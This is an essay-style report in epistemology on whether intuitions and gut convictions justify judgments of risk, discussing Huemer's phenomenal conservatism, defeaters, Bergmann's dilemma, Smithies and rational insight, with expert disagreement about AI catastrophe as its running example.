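# Intuitions as evidence for judgments of risk: phenomenal conservatism, rational insight and their critics

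## What an intuition is, and what it would take for one to count as evidence of risk

An intuition, as most philosophers use the word, is a state in which a claim strikes a person as true when she thinks about it, without her having reasoned her way to it. Philosophers often rely on intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) gives the example of a surgeon who could save five patients by secretly killing one healthy visitor and sharing out her organs. Most people have the intuition that this would be wrong, and philosophers count it against any moral theory on which the surgeon should do it. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether an intuition is a reason to believe anything, and if so, why. The same question comes up in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where many people feel strongly that the technology will, or won't, end in catastrophe,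 but can't fully say why.

Suppose Ruth and Paul have read the same essays about AI and can both summarise the arguments on each side. Ruth finds it obvious that building machines far more capable than people will probably end in disaster, while Paul finds the idea absurd. Both can give some reasons when pressed, but they admit that these don't account for how sure they feel. Ruth would be nearly as worried if her best argument failed, and Paul dismissed the idea before he had heard any argument against it.

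Real disputants are rarely so well matched. Among AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun regards it as effectively zero. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with work on AI safety were also the least concerned, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in what people have read. But reading and discussion do not always close it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces the dispute mainly to different causal models, forecasts and conceptions of intelligence, and only secondarily to moral conflict. It also cites an earlier project in which small groups of opposed experts spent months in structured discussion and converged very little. None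 of this proves that feelings drive the remaining disagreement, since people may be able to explain why they hold different causal models, and the arguments they make in public need not match their private reasoning. Ruth and Paul represent whatever disagreement remains once both sides know the same arguments.

### Seeming and believing

Philosophers use the word "seeming" for a mental state in which something strikes a person as true, and they distinguish it from belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* gives several examples: it looks to someone as if there is a squirrel outside the window, he seems to remember what he ate at his last meal, and he seems to himself to be slightly thirsty. When he considers the claim that nothing completely blue is at the same time red, that seems true as well. An intuition is a seeming of this last, intellectual kind, which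 comes from thinking about a question rather than from the senses, memory or explicit reasoning. In an example from the philosopher George Bealer, a student meets a law of logic that at first seems neither true nor false, but after she reflects for a moment, it just seems true.

A gut conviction is a strong intuition about how likely or dangerous something is, held without stated grounds that account for its strength. Ruth and Paul both have one. They can have grounds, even good ones, as long as those grounds don't fully explain how strongly they feel.

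A claim can seem true to someone who does not believe it. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length lie side by side, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with fins that open outwards. The line with the open fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines several times and firmly believes that they are equal. Intuitions can persist in the same way. In a paradox, several claims each seem true although they cannot all be true, and a person who has worked out which one to reject often finds that it still seems true to her.

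David Lewis held that intuitions are just opinions, and Peter van Inwagen suggested that some may be tendencies that draw us towards a belief without making us accept it. The Müller-Lyer illusion counts against Lewis's view, because the lines still look unequal to people who believe they are equal. Michael Huemer, the leading defender of the view that seemings can justify beliefs, denies that a seeming is an inclination to believe, and Tucker sets out several of his arguments in *Seemings and Justification*. A person may be so used to an illusion that she no longer feels any pull to believe it, though it looks the same as ever. Or she may feel drawn to believe something only because she wants it to be true, when it doesn't seem true to her. Huemer concludes that a seeming is a distinct kind of experience. Timothy Williamson reports that when he examines his own mind he finds no such experience,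 only a conscious inclination to believe.

Whether Ruth's conviction is a belief or a separate seeming affects whether it can be evidence. Richard Foley imagined a person who believes a claim even though his evidence falls just short of justifying it. If merely believing a claim gave it some support, his belief would become justified as soon as he formed it, which is plainly wrong. So if Ruth's conviction is only her belief that catastrophe is likely, she cannot also cite it as evidence that catastrophe is likely. For the conviction to add anything, there has to be a seeming that is separate from the belief and gives rise to it.

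It is hard to tell whether Ruth has a seeming as well as a belief. As Tucker points out, a person who says "it seems to me that the best economic policy is so and so" may only be reporting a tentative opinion, and "it seems to me that AI will end badly" could easily be a remark of that kind. One rough test is whether catastrophe would still strike Ruth as likely after someone argued her out of the belief, just as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to people who know the lines are equal. If it did, that would suggest a seeming. If the feeling vanished along with the belief, she may have had only the belief.

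Another of Tucker's examples fits Ruth and Paul rather well. He and a stranger look at the same woman's face, and their visual images may be exactly alike, but it seems obvious only to Tucker that she is his wife. The same input can produce different seemings in two people, and here Tucker is better placed because he knows her. We would like to know whether either Ruth or Paul has anything comparable to that knowledge. Both feel sure, so the strength of their feelings doesn't settle the question.

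### Reasons that hold until something defeats them

The claim in this debate is that a seeming can supply prima facie justification for what it presents as true, though nobody says that a seeming is proof. Prima facie justification is a reason to believe something, and it holds unless there is a defeater. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification, which it can do in two different ways.

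The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives an example of a rebutting defeater, which supports the opposite conclusion. Someone takes a spoonful from a bowl labelled "sugar", tastes her coffee, and discovers salt. The label gave her a good reason to believe that the bowl held sugar, but the taste gives her a better reason to believe that it doesn't. An undercutting defeater instead shows that the source of a belief is untrustworthy. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on the assembly line. The superintendent then tells him that red lamps are shining on them to show up hairline cracks. The widgets may well be red, but he has learned that their looking red is no guide to whether they are.

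People tend to confuse rebutting with undercutting when they argue about AI. Strong evidence that engineers can keep very capable systems under control would rebut Ruth's conviction. A discovery that she would feel just as alarmed whether or not the danger was real would only undercut it, and experiments on order and wording might reveal this. Such a discovery would not support Paul's view. Even if Ruth's alarm is a poor guide, that is no evidence that AI is safe, just as the lamps are no evidence that the widgets are blue. And if whatever distorts Ruth's judgment also distorts Paul's, his is undercut as much as hers.

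A defeater weakens or removes a person's justification for a belief only if she learns of it. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field. If the owner tells her that he keeps no sheep there, she loses her justification. If he has told only the neighbours, she is still reasonable in believing what she sees, though she may not *know* that there is a sheep. By the same reasoning, Ruth could be justified in her conviction today and less justified next week, after reading research on how such convictions arise, even if nothing about AI had changed. A defeater can itself be defeated, for example if a second employee told the factory visitor that the superintendent likes to tease guests about the lights.

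Michael Bergmann has described a further kind of defeater that can undermine gut convictions directly. In his example, Johnny believes that he will turn into a zombie as soon as he dies. He looks for his reasons and finds none, and his belief is defeated when he realises that it is the sort one should hold only with evidence. A forecast of catastrophe also seems to need evidence, as does a confident forecast that there will be none. Ruth can reply that, unlike Johnny, she has a reason, namely that catastrophe strikes her as likely. Her reply succeeds, at least initially, on Huemer's principle that what seems true is some reason to believe it. Robert Audi holds that a person who defends a belief by saying "It seems true to me", but can connect the seeming to no source such as perception, has failed to justify the belief. Chudnoff quotes this passage with sympathy in a review of *Seemings and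 Justification*. But Audi counts intuition among the traditional basic sources, along with perception, memory and consciousness, so Ruth can still answer his objection if her feeling is an intuition of the right kind.

### How likely, how bad, how acceptable

A feeling about risk can concern several things, because the word "risk" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes, among other meanings, the probability of an unwanted event from its statistical expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by some measure of severity, often the number of deaths. Risk analysts have mostly used the word in the second sense since an influential study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. Whether a risk is acceptable is a further question. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, treats the question of when it is ethical to impose a danger on a whole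 society separately from how to define or evaluate the danger.

When Ruth says that AI is terribly dangerous, she may mean that a catastrophe is likely. She may mean that it would be so bad that even a small chance is alarming. Or she may mean that no company has the right to impose such a risk on everyone else, whatever the odds. Paul could accept the last two claims and still find the first absurd.

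A choice discussed in the encyclopedia shows how far these can diverge. One option carries a 1 in 1,000 probability that one person will die, and the other a 1 in 100,000 probability that fifty people will die. The first accident is a hundred times more likely, and its expected number of deaths is also higher, at 0.001 compared with 0.0005. Yet it seems morally reasonable to prefer the first option because it rules out the large disaster, even though a rule of minimising expected deaths does not permit this choice. Someone who feels this way dreads the second option more, so if she took her dread as a measure of how likely each accident was, she would get the order backwards.

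Decision theorists draw a related distinction between pessimism and cautiousness. A pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than is most plausible. A cautious person tries to keep the probability of the worst outcomes as small as possible, even if that lowers the expected benefit, and her beliefs about what will happen may be accurate. Ruth could be cautious about AI without being pessimistic about it, and she might not be able to tell by introspection which of the two her feeling expresses. The common phrase "risk perception" doesn't help here because, according to the encyclopedia's entry on risk, people's assessments of danger are a matter of attitudes and expectations, not of perception in the strict sense.

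Only a feeling about likelihood could be direct evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but a feeling about acceptability is much closer to the cases that philosophers of intuition have in mind. If it strikes Ruth as wrong to gamble with everyone's survival, she has a moral intuition, like the one about the surgeon.

### From logic and ethics to the chance of an event

Philosophers developed their theories of seemings mostly for perception, logic and ethics. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition include the claims that a square cannot have five sides and that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. The entry also mentions a parent's sense that her child is innocent of a crime, an archaeologist's hunch about where an ancient site lies and an experienced nurse's immediate judgment that an infant has sepsis, but it treats these as a different kind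 of state. According to Marcus William Hunt, Bealer is stricter still and limits intuitions to propositions that are necessary and knowable independently of experience, to separate them from guesses and hunches. The claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe is not such a proposition, because its truth depends on how machines, companies and governments happen to behave.

Huemer's view is broader. Lasonen-Aarnio (2017), in *Not So Phenomenal!*, a handout criticising the view, quotes him as offering a single account of our justified beliefs about the external world, the past, values and the future. The wording of his principle does not exclude forecasts. But the examples in *Evidence Is Seemings*, his short restatement, are the senses, obvious truths of logic, memory and knowledge of one's own mind. He also discusses a detective who believes that a suspect is guilty, but the detective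 reaches that belief through a chain of inference from what investigators saw at the crime scene and in the laboratory. Most reasonable beliefs about the future likewise seem to be inferred from appearances, rather than to come from a future event simply striking someone as likely.

The nurse may be a better model for Ruth than the logician. Research has shown that experienced nurses, firefighters and chess players reach judgments without consciously weighing the options, so a judgment can draw on a lot of information that the person couldn't list. But the nurse has seen many infants and can observe the one she is judging. Nobody has watched a series of civilisations build machines more capable than themselves and noted how many survived. A researcher who has worked with AI systems for years may have good hunches about how the next one will behave, and it would take a further argument to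 show that this skill extends to predicting what will happen to humanity. Such an argument may exist, but the theories of intuition don't supply it by themselves.

Ruth's feeling presents catastrophe as likely but does not come with a number. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A person who is as confident of rain as of drawing a heart from a shuffled pack has a credence of 0.25 in rain. A credence describes a person's confidence, whereas professional risk analysis, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, works with objective frequencies or propensities. People who argue about AI call their credence in human extinction or a comparable catastrophe their "P(doom)", although definitions vary between surveys.

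The rest of this report covers two theories on which intuitions justify beliefs, two objections to those theories, two families of experiments on how intuitions vary, how accurate intuitive risk judgments have been where the truth is known, and two cases about AI.

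## Huemer's principle that what seems true is some reason to believe it

Michael Huemer calls his view phenomenal conservatism. In his 2001 book *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, he wrote that a person to whom something seems true "thereby has at least prima facie justification" for believing it. In *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism* (2007), he weakened the claim, holding that, in the absence of defeaters, such a person thereby has at least "some degree of justification" for believing it.

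Both versions allow for defeaters, so they differ only in how much justification a seeming supplies. Huemer meant the 2001 version to cover justification strong enough for outright belief, but he came to think this too generous. If a woman has a hazy, wavering impression that she locked her front door, it is implausible that this alone entitles her to believe outright that she did. On the 2007 version, her impression still gives her some justification. In *Phenomenal conservatism and the problem of reflective awareness*, Moretti notes that Huemer seems to go on assuming that a clear and firm seeming justifies full belief when nothing defeats it. Moretti thinks most of the debate is about this stronger claim.

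The word "thereby" in Huemer's principle matters as much as the amount of justification. It means that the seeming itself provides the justification. Someone who sees a cat on a chair does not first have to establish that her eyes are working or that she is awake. Huemer also doesn't claim that seemings are guaranteed to be right most of the time.

James Pryor defended a similar principle in 2000, usually known as dogmatism, but only for perception. Pryor holds that a person who has a visual experience of a hand in front of her has justification for believing that a hand is there, even if she has no independent reason to rule out a hallucination. He attributes this to the "phenomenal force" of perception, the feeling that we can tell something is so just by having the experience. Some philosophers also use "dogmatism" for Huemer's broader view. A person can accept Pryor's principle and still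 deny that Ruth's conviction about AI justifies anything, since she does not see or hear the catastrophe. Ruth needs Huemer's principle, which covers seemings of every kind.

### The case for the principle

The principle's most obvious attraction is that one rule accounts for very different beliefs. A man believes that there is an apple on the table, that he walked home yesterday, that seven and four make eleven, and that it would be wrong to push someone in front of a train. If we keep asking why he believes each of these, he will probably end up answering that it just seems so. The rule also fits how we talk about small children. We say a toddler has good reason to think the dog is in the room, although she could not form the thought that her eyesight is reliable.

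Huemer's principle also offers a way out of Agrippa's trilemma. If every justified belief needs support from another belief, the chain of support must stop at an unsupported belief, circle back on itself, or go on forever, and none of these looks satisfactory. On Huemer's view the chain can stop at a seeming, which is not a belief and needs no justification. If it looks to a woman as though the cat is on the chair, we can ask whether she is justified in believing that it is, but it makes little sense to ask whether she is justified in having it look that way to her.

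The principle has a similar use against scepticism. A sceptic may argue that we have no reason to believe we have hands unless we can first rule out that a demon is deceiving us, or that we can't trust our memories unless we can rule out that the universe began a moment ago. Philosophers have not agreed on a way to meet this demand. Huemer rejects it, because on his view the appearance of a hand justifies belief in the hand even if nobody has ruled out the demon. He answers the moral sceptic in the same way. Some critics find these replies too easy, and some argue that they conflict with the rules of probability.

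Matthew McGrath gives an argument closer to common sense. Suppose that something seems true to you, and you have no good evidence against it and no good evidence that the seeming is unreliable. You could believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. Disbelieving it without contrary evidence would be unreasonable, and McGrath thinks suspending judgment would be too, since it does seem true. Belief is then the only reasonable option.

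Tucker objects that McGrath's "reasonable" may mean no more than "consistent". If a man believes for no good reason that he is in London, then to be consistent he must also believe that he isn't in Paris, but neither belief is justified. Moretti replies that, unlike mere consistency, McGrath's reasonableness gives way to contrary evidence, as justification does. If you learn that your seeming has an even chance of being wrong, it is no longer reasonable to believe what seems true. But a man who kept believing that he was in London despite similar evidence would still be committed to believing that he wasn't in Paris.

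This reply seems right to me, but McGrath's argument concerns a person with no defeaters, and few adults are in that position about a large and complicated question.

### The self-defeat argument

Huemer's most ambitious argument aims to show that nobody could be justified in rejecting his principle. It depends on the difference between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. A man may know the scientific evidence for evolution and yet believe in evolution only because his tarot reader told him to. He has justification for the belief, but his belief is not a justified one. With that distinction in place, the argument runs as follows:

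1. All beliefs that are serious candidates for being justified rest on how things seem to the believer.
2. A belief is justified only if it rests on something that supplies justification.
3. So if seemings supply no justification, no belief is justified.
4. If phenomenal conservatism is false, seemings supply no justification.
5. So if phenomenal conservatism is false, no belief is justified, and that includes the belief that it is false.

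The first premise excludes beliefs that come from faith, self-deception or wishful thinking, which Huemer does not regard as plausible candidates for justification. The conclusion is also weaker than the claim that phenomenal conservatism is true. That claim requires the further premise that at least some of our beliefs are justified, which nearly everyone except a sceptic will grant.

A counterexample from Peter Markie illustrates how Huemer's self-defeat argument is supposed to work against critics. A man looks at a walnut tree and, because of a brain malfunction, it simply seems to him that someone planted it on April 24, 1914. On Huemer's principle, he has some justification for believing this if he has no defeaters. Many people find this absurd and reject the principle. But they reject it because it seems to them that the man has no justification, and if seemings justify nothing, this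 one doesn't justify rejecting the principle.

Huemer also answers the example directly in his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal conservatism. Any normal adult knows that people can't tell when a tree was planted by looking at it, and so would have a defeater. If we imagine someone without that knowledge, the case becomes so strange that we should not trust our reactions to it much.

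Critics have attacked the premise that beliefs rest on seemings. Earl Conee points out that people often justifiably infer conclusions that never strike them as true in themselves. Someone who works out 854 − 77 on paper believes that the answer is 777 because of the calculation. Huemer can reply that the belief still rests on earlier seemings, since each step of the subtraction seemed correct. John DePoe, Ali Hasan and Michael Tooley raise a harder problem. They hold that some or all of our beliefs rest on acquaintance, which is direct awareness of a fact. Unlike a seeming, acquaintance requires the fact to exist. A man who hallucinates a pink rat has an appearance of one but isn't acquainted with one, because there is no rat. If critics can base their rejection of phenomenal conservatism on acquaintance, that rejection does not defeat itself. Huemer says that experience supports his premise,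 but Michael DePaul and Markie object that he gives too little evidence for it.

The weakest step, in my view, is the claim that seemings supply no justification if phenomenal conservatism is false. Huemer's principle covers all seemings, so it would be false if only some of them justified beliefs. Laurence BonJour makes this general point, and others have proposed specific restrictions. Tooley suggests that a seeming justifies a belief without inference only if no other seeming caused it. Markie suggests that a seeming justifies a belief only if it comes from a special kind of know-how. A critic who accepts such a restriction can coherently reject Huemer's principle on the basis of a seeming that the restriction allows. Huemer treats his principle as the weakest view worth considering that gives appearances any weight, but Markie's proposal looks like a serious rival.

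The choice between them affects whether gut convictions count as evidence. An experienced nurse who senses that an infant has sepsis would pass Markie's test, because she has learned to recognise sepsis. The man with the walnut tree would fail it, and so might well a person who feels sure that a new technology will end in disaster, unless she has some comparable skill. So even if the self-defeat argument refutes those who give seemings no weight, it leaves open whether a seeming like hers has any. Several of Huemer's allies, including Tucker and William Lycan, have distanced themselves from the argument, and Moretti calls it "quite shaky".

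### Convictions that follow a long argument

Huemer first offered his principle as an account of beliefs that a person does not infer from other beliefs. He has since extended it to inference, which matters for risk because people also become convinced of a danger by following an argument. Smithies reports the 2016 version in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*. Absent defeaters, a person has justification for inferring a conclusion as long as the premises seem true to her, the conclusion seems to follow from them, and the conclusion seems true as a result. Huemer uses the term "inferential appearance" for the sense that premises make a conclusion certain or likely. His 2013 version also required the person to have justification for the premises. Even supporters of phenomenal conservatism disagree about whether the extension works.

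Surprisingly, the principle implies that a bad argument can justify a belief. Suppose a woman's reasoning contains a fallacy, but it seems sound to her and she has no reason to doubt it. Many philosophers would say her conclusion is unjustified. Huemer argues that she ought to accept it, because she hasn't noticed the mistake and so could not explain why she rejected it.

Long arguments offer many opportunities for mistakes of this kind. An argument for a coming disaster might have ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being true if the steps before it are true. A reader who accepts each step may feel that the conclusion is well supported, although the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. On Huemer's extension, she has some justification for the conclusion until she multiplies the probabilities or someone shows her the result. The same applies to a ten-step argument that nothing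 will go wrong.

Tooley has raised a different worry, about double counting. When a person correctly infers a conclusion from premises she is justified in believing, the conclusion will usually then seem true to her. Phenomenal conservatism appears to give her two justifications for it, one from the inference and one from the new seeming, when she should have only one. It is easy to make this mistake in practice. For example, someone might read a persuasive argument that a dam is unsafe, come to feel strongly that it will burst, and then offer the feeling as further evidence. Unless the feeling has some other source, she is counting the argument twice.

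A person may also forget an argument but keep the conviction it gave her. Huemer holds that her belief can stay justified because of how things seemed to her when she formed it. Smithies describes two people whose minds are exactly alike on Friday. Both believe the same thing, but only one had justification when he formed the belief on Monday. On Huemer's account, only that man is still justified on Friday. Smithies objects that this conflicts with Huemer's own claim that if everything seems the same to a person in two cases, she ought to believe the same things in both. Huemer's account also implies that some gut convictions may be justified because they came from good arguments that people have since forgotten. But the people who hold them cannot tell which convictions these are. A person who is sure that the dam will burst, and can't say why, might have read an engineer's report ten years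 ago or might have seen a disaster film.

### Bergmann's dilemma

Michael Bergmann, who devised the example of Johnny and the zombie, has argued against internalism, the family of theories to which Huemer's belongs. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is in the believer's mind. Many of them were impressed by BonJour's story of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could have it. Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most readers think the belief is unjustified because, as far as Norman can tell, it is no better than a stray hunch and is true only by accident. Internalists conclude that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware of something that supports it.

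Bergmann asks what this awareness involves. If the person must think of the supporting thing as relevant to the truth of her belief, that thought must be justified too. She must then be aware of something that supports it, and have a further justified thought about that, and so on without end. No human being could do this, so nobody would be justified in believing anything. If she only has to be aware of the supporting thing, without thinking of it as relevant, then Bergmann says her belief is still true by accident from her point of view, and she is no better off than Norman.

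To show that the second option fails for seemings, Bergmann imagines a person with a severe cognitive malfunction. A claim seems true to her, but she cannot see any connection between its seeming true and its being true. She believes it anyway, for some silly reason. If the claim turns out to be true, that is an accident from her point of view.

Moretti and Piazza (2015), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Bergmann's Dilemma*, agree about the accident but deny that it counts against Huemer's principle. The woman believes the claim because of something silly, not because it seems true to her, and phenomenal conservatives say only that a belief is justified if it rests on the seeming.

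Moretti and Piazza then distinguish two ways a mental state can justify a belief. A pain in a man's leg directly justifies his belief that his leg hurts. The pain can also justify his belief that his anaesthetic has worn off, but only indirectly, because he infers this from the fact that he is in pain and needs to understand what pain has to do with anaesthetics. They concede to Bergmann that a person must see the mental state's relevance when the justification is indirect. They find no reason to require this when it is direct, as it is on Huemer's principle. If their reply succeeds, a seeming can justify a person's belief even if she has no view about whether her seemings are reliable.

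A person may slip from relying on a gut conviction to citing it as evidence. If Ruth believes catastrophe is likely simply because it strikes her that way, she is relying on her seeming directly. If she tells Paul, "I have a very strong feeling about this, and that should count for something," she is reasoning from the fact that she has the feeling. According to Moretti and Piazza, she then needs grounds for thinking that such feelings are connected to the truth.

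McAllister, in *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism*, also defends the second option, but he thinks earlier replies did not explain why a seeming removes the accident. He argues that when something seems true to a person, she feels directly aware of its truth. Because this feeling is part of the seeming, she doesn't need a separate thought about the seeming's relevance. Critics respond with a version of Norman's story in which it strongly seems to him that the President is in New York. Hasan and Jack Lyons say that his belief is still as unjustified as before.

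McAllister answers that people who think Norman is wrong to trust his clairvoyant experience are picturing an ordinary adult. Such an adult has strong evidence that clairvoyance does not exist, knows that the President is usually not where the experience places him, and has a fairly accurate idea of his own abilities. He therefore has defeaters for the belief, whether or not he ever thinks about them. A Norman without defeaters would have to be something like a giant toddler, and McAllister does not find it obvious that a toddler would be wrong to trust the experience.

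This is a good defence of the principle, but it gives little support to people with unusual convictions. According to McAllister, any seeming that doesn't come from an established rational faculty comes with an undercutting defeater. We have no recognised faculty for sensing how an epidemic or a technology will turn out in the long run. If McAllister is right, an adult with a bare conviction that one will end in disaster, or that it will be safe, starts out with a reason to doubt that conviction.

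### Smithies on evidence that does not consist of seemings

Smithies divides phenomenal conservatism into three claims. The weak claim is that a seeming always supplies some defeasible justification. The strong claim is that only seemings do, and the global claim is that all justification is determined by what seems true strongly enough on balance. He accepts the weak claim and rejects the other two.

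One of his examples concerns knowledge of one's own mind. If a woman visualises a red bus, that gives her evidence that she is visualising one. On the strong claim she would also need an inner appearance of her visualising, much as seeing a real bus gives her an appearance of the bus. Smithies doubts that there are such inner appearances, and he borrows an exercise from Sydney Shoemaker to explain why. You hold up both hands and shift your attention from one to the other, then from your visual experience of the first hand to your visual experience of the second. The second time, you differ only in thinking about your experiences instead of your hands, so there seems to be no inner looking that could produce a separate appearance.

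Background beliefs raise another difficulty. A spotted flycatcher looks the same to an expert and a novice birdwatcher, but only the expert knows that spotted flycatchers look like this, so only the expert has justification for identifying it. A follower of Tucker could reply that the bird does seem different to the expert, just as a woman's face seems different to her husband and to a stranger. But in another of Smithies's cases, a friend predicts that you can finish a difficult hike. You know that this friend has been unreliable in the past but can't recall this at the moment. You lack justification for believing the prediction, although nothing that now seems true to you explains why.

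Smithies proposes replacing phenomenal conservatism with a view he calls phenomenal accessibilism. On this view, a person's evidence includes all the facts about her present experiences, whether or not they are seemings, and facts about what she believes and wants. She is always in a position to know what she has justification for believing. Believing something also gives her some defeasible justification for it. Richard Foley's example of the man whose evidence falls just short targets this kind of view, so Smithies must answer that objection.

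Smithies's view of intuition matters even more for gut convictions, because he denies that intuitions are seemings in Huemer's sense. When we see something, the experience presents it to us, whereas a judgment only asserts it. He thinks that intuitions and the sense that a conclusion follows are like judgments in this respect, and so can justify a belief only if they are justified themselves. Tucker suggests that people with blindsight, who can make reliable guesses about objects they don't consciously see, have weak seemings that explain their success. Smithies replies that they may have hunches, but that hunches, like intuitions, don't present anything.

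If Smithies is right, Ruth could accept the weak claim and gain nothing from her intuition, although she might gain a little from merely believing there is a danger. He admits that introspection won't settle whether intuitions are enough like perceptions. He argues that we should choose the answer with more plausible consequences for what people are justified in believing, so a defender of intuition can't make her case simply by reporting how vivid her intuitions are.

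### What a person with a gut conviction gets

Suppose it clearly seems to a woman who lives below a dam that the dam will burst. If Huemer is right about intuitions, she has some justification for believing that it will, even without an argument, unless something defeats that justification. Smithies reads Huemer as holding that the degree of justification is proportional to the strength of the seeming, and that when a person's own seemings conflict, the stronger one prevails. But neither of Huemer's formulations specifies how much justification she has, or includes a scale for converting the strength of a seeming into a probability. If it seems just as strongly to her neighbour that the dam is sound, he has as much justification for his belief as she has for hers, provided neither of them has any defeaters.

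Having some justification for a belief also does not mean having enough to act on it. Huemer makes this point in reply to Tooley's example of a man to whom it simply seems that he should kill everyone who rejects his religion. When a belief has extremely serious practical consequences, Huemer says, a person may need more justification and a more thorough investigation before acting on it. The woman might reasonably ring the water company on the strength of her feeling, but she would need more justification to have the valley evacuated.

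Moretti argues that people can lose even this modest justification just by thinking about it. Suppose the woman notices her feeling and wonders where it came from. She may have picked up on signs of danger, but the feeling might also come from an anxious temperament, or from a fear that has coloured how things look to her. If she has no independent reason to rule out such explanations, Moretti says, her feeling no longer justifies her belief. If she does have such a reason, perhaps because her worries about buildings have usually proved correct, she may still be justified, but her justification now comes from reasoning about her record.

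Moretti applies this to ordinary perception as well, where it is easy to resist. Huemer could say that requiring people to rule out demons before they trust their eyes just repeats the sceptic's demand. But an anxious temperament, unlike a demon, is not a far-fetched possibility. A person who sees a cat on a chair can reasonably ignore the demon, and still need to ask whether she feels certain about the dam because she is an anxious person.

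## Rational insight, and whether it can reach a claim about the future

Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, they have some reason to believe it until something defeats that reason. On this principle, a logician who finds a law of logic obvious and an anxious woman who feels certain that a dam will burst both have some justification. Rationalists think the logician has something more, which Laurence BonJour calls rational insight, a direct grasp, by thought alone, that a proposition is or must be true. BonJour, George Bealer and Elijah Chudnoff have each tried to describe what happens in such an insight. If any of them is right, a vivid feeling about a dam or a new technology may not belong in the same class as a feeling about logic.

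### Seeing that nothing is red and green all over

The usual example of rational insight is the claim that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* compares it with the claim that some ripe tomatoes are now red all over but were green all over weeks earlier. A person is justified in believing the claim about tomatoes only if they have looked at some or heard from someone who has. Nobody tests the first claim by inspecting surfaces, and if someone reported an exception, we would assume that they had misunderstood the claim.

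BonJour describes the experience of rational insight in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). Once he understands what it is for a surface to be red all over and what it is for one to be green all over, he sees, apparently directly, that no surface could be both at once. He does not derive this from definitions, and he thinks nobody could. He also distinguishes it from a brute conviction, because he seems to grasp why the claim has to be true, given what the two colours are like.

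Bealer, in *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* (1998), agrees that we know the incompatibility of colours by intuition, not by definition. In his account, when we have a rational intuition, a claim seems true and it also seems that things could not be otherwise. He contrasts this with physical intuitions, such as our sense that a house will fall if someone undermines it. We are confident that the house will fall, but it doesn't seem that it *must*, since we can make sense of it staying where it was or even rising into the air. Bealer does not think physical intuitions belong with the intuitions that philosophers and mathematicians rely on.

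He then asks why rational intuitions should count as evidence, and argues that happening to be reliable is not enough. He imagines a creature whose guesses about extremely difficult necessary truths are always right because it receives the answers by telepathy from brilliant beings. Guessing still gives the creature no evidence. Bealer concludes that a basic source of evidence must have a *necessary* connection with truth. He requires that anyone in good enough mental conditions who worked the source's results into a theory would be right about most of them, which allows for some error.

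An example about an invented word explains where such a connection could come from. A woman starts calling certain shapes, including pentagons and octagons, "multigons", but has never considered triangles. Suppose her concept covers either all closed straight-sided figures or only those with at least five sides. If she is alert and understands the question, her intuition about whether a triangle could be a multigon should match whichever concept she has. If it didn't, we would say that something was interfering with her thinking or that she had no definite concept. So for Bealer, fully understanding a concept includes getting such questions right. He adds that human beings only approximate the ideal conditions, and do so best by working together over generations, and that we can trust our answers more when the questions are more elementary.

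Chudnoff's account is closer to Huemer's. In *The nature of intuitive justification*, Chudnoff (2010) accepts the same principle for intuitions, but he traces the justification to one feature of the experience, which he calls presentational phenomenology. Suppose a post hides the middle of a dog from you. It looks as if the dog has a middle, but you don't seem to see the middle itself. When the dog walks into the open, you do, and so you seem to be aware of what makes it true that the dog has a middle. In *Intuition* (2013), Chudnoff holds that something similar can happen in thought. On his account, when you consider red and green, it strikes you that a surface can't be both colours all over, and you also seem to be aware of one colour excluding the other.

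The woman below the dam has a seeming in Huemer's sense, but she probably meets none of these conditions. She can see no reason why the dam has to burst, and she can easily imagine it holding. She may understand dams and water perfectly well, but that doesn't settle what this particular dam will do. Nor does she seem to be aware of the future flood in the way you are aware of the dog's middle once it comes into view.

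Bealer makes the same point about risk in *The Incoherence of Empiricism*. He mentions the belief that walking alone on unlit urban streets is risky, and the belief that it is unwise to build houses in flood plains. Both are common sense, he says, but we have no a priori intuition that either is true. ("A priori" means justified independently of experience.)

Some people feel that a catastrophe *must* happen, but that feeling wouldn't give them a rational insight. Albert Casullo, in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, notes that Bealer's account allows a contingent truth, one that could have been false, to seem necessary by mistake. The claim that AI will destroy humanity would at best be such a truth, since it is plainly possible that everyone stops building AI tomorrow. A feeling that the catastrophe is inevitable is therefore either a mistake about what is possible or an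 expression of great confidence in a forecast.

### Whether empiricism undermines itself

Empiricists hold that all our basic evidence comes from experience. If strict empiricism is right, neither the intuition about red and green nor any intuition about AI is evidence. In his half of *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), a symposium with P. F. Strawson, Bealer argues that this view undermines itself.

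An empiricist has to decide what counts as an observation, what counts as an explanation, and when one theory is simpler than another. Bealer calls these classifications starting points and says that empiricists rely on their intuitions to make them. If those intuitions were unreliable, the errors would spread through every theory built on them, and the empiricist would have no way of finding them. Someone with astigmatism can use their other senses to discover that they misjudge shapes, but an empiricist who was wrong about what counts as an observation would have nothing reliable to check that judgment against.

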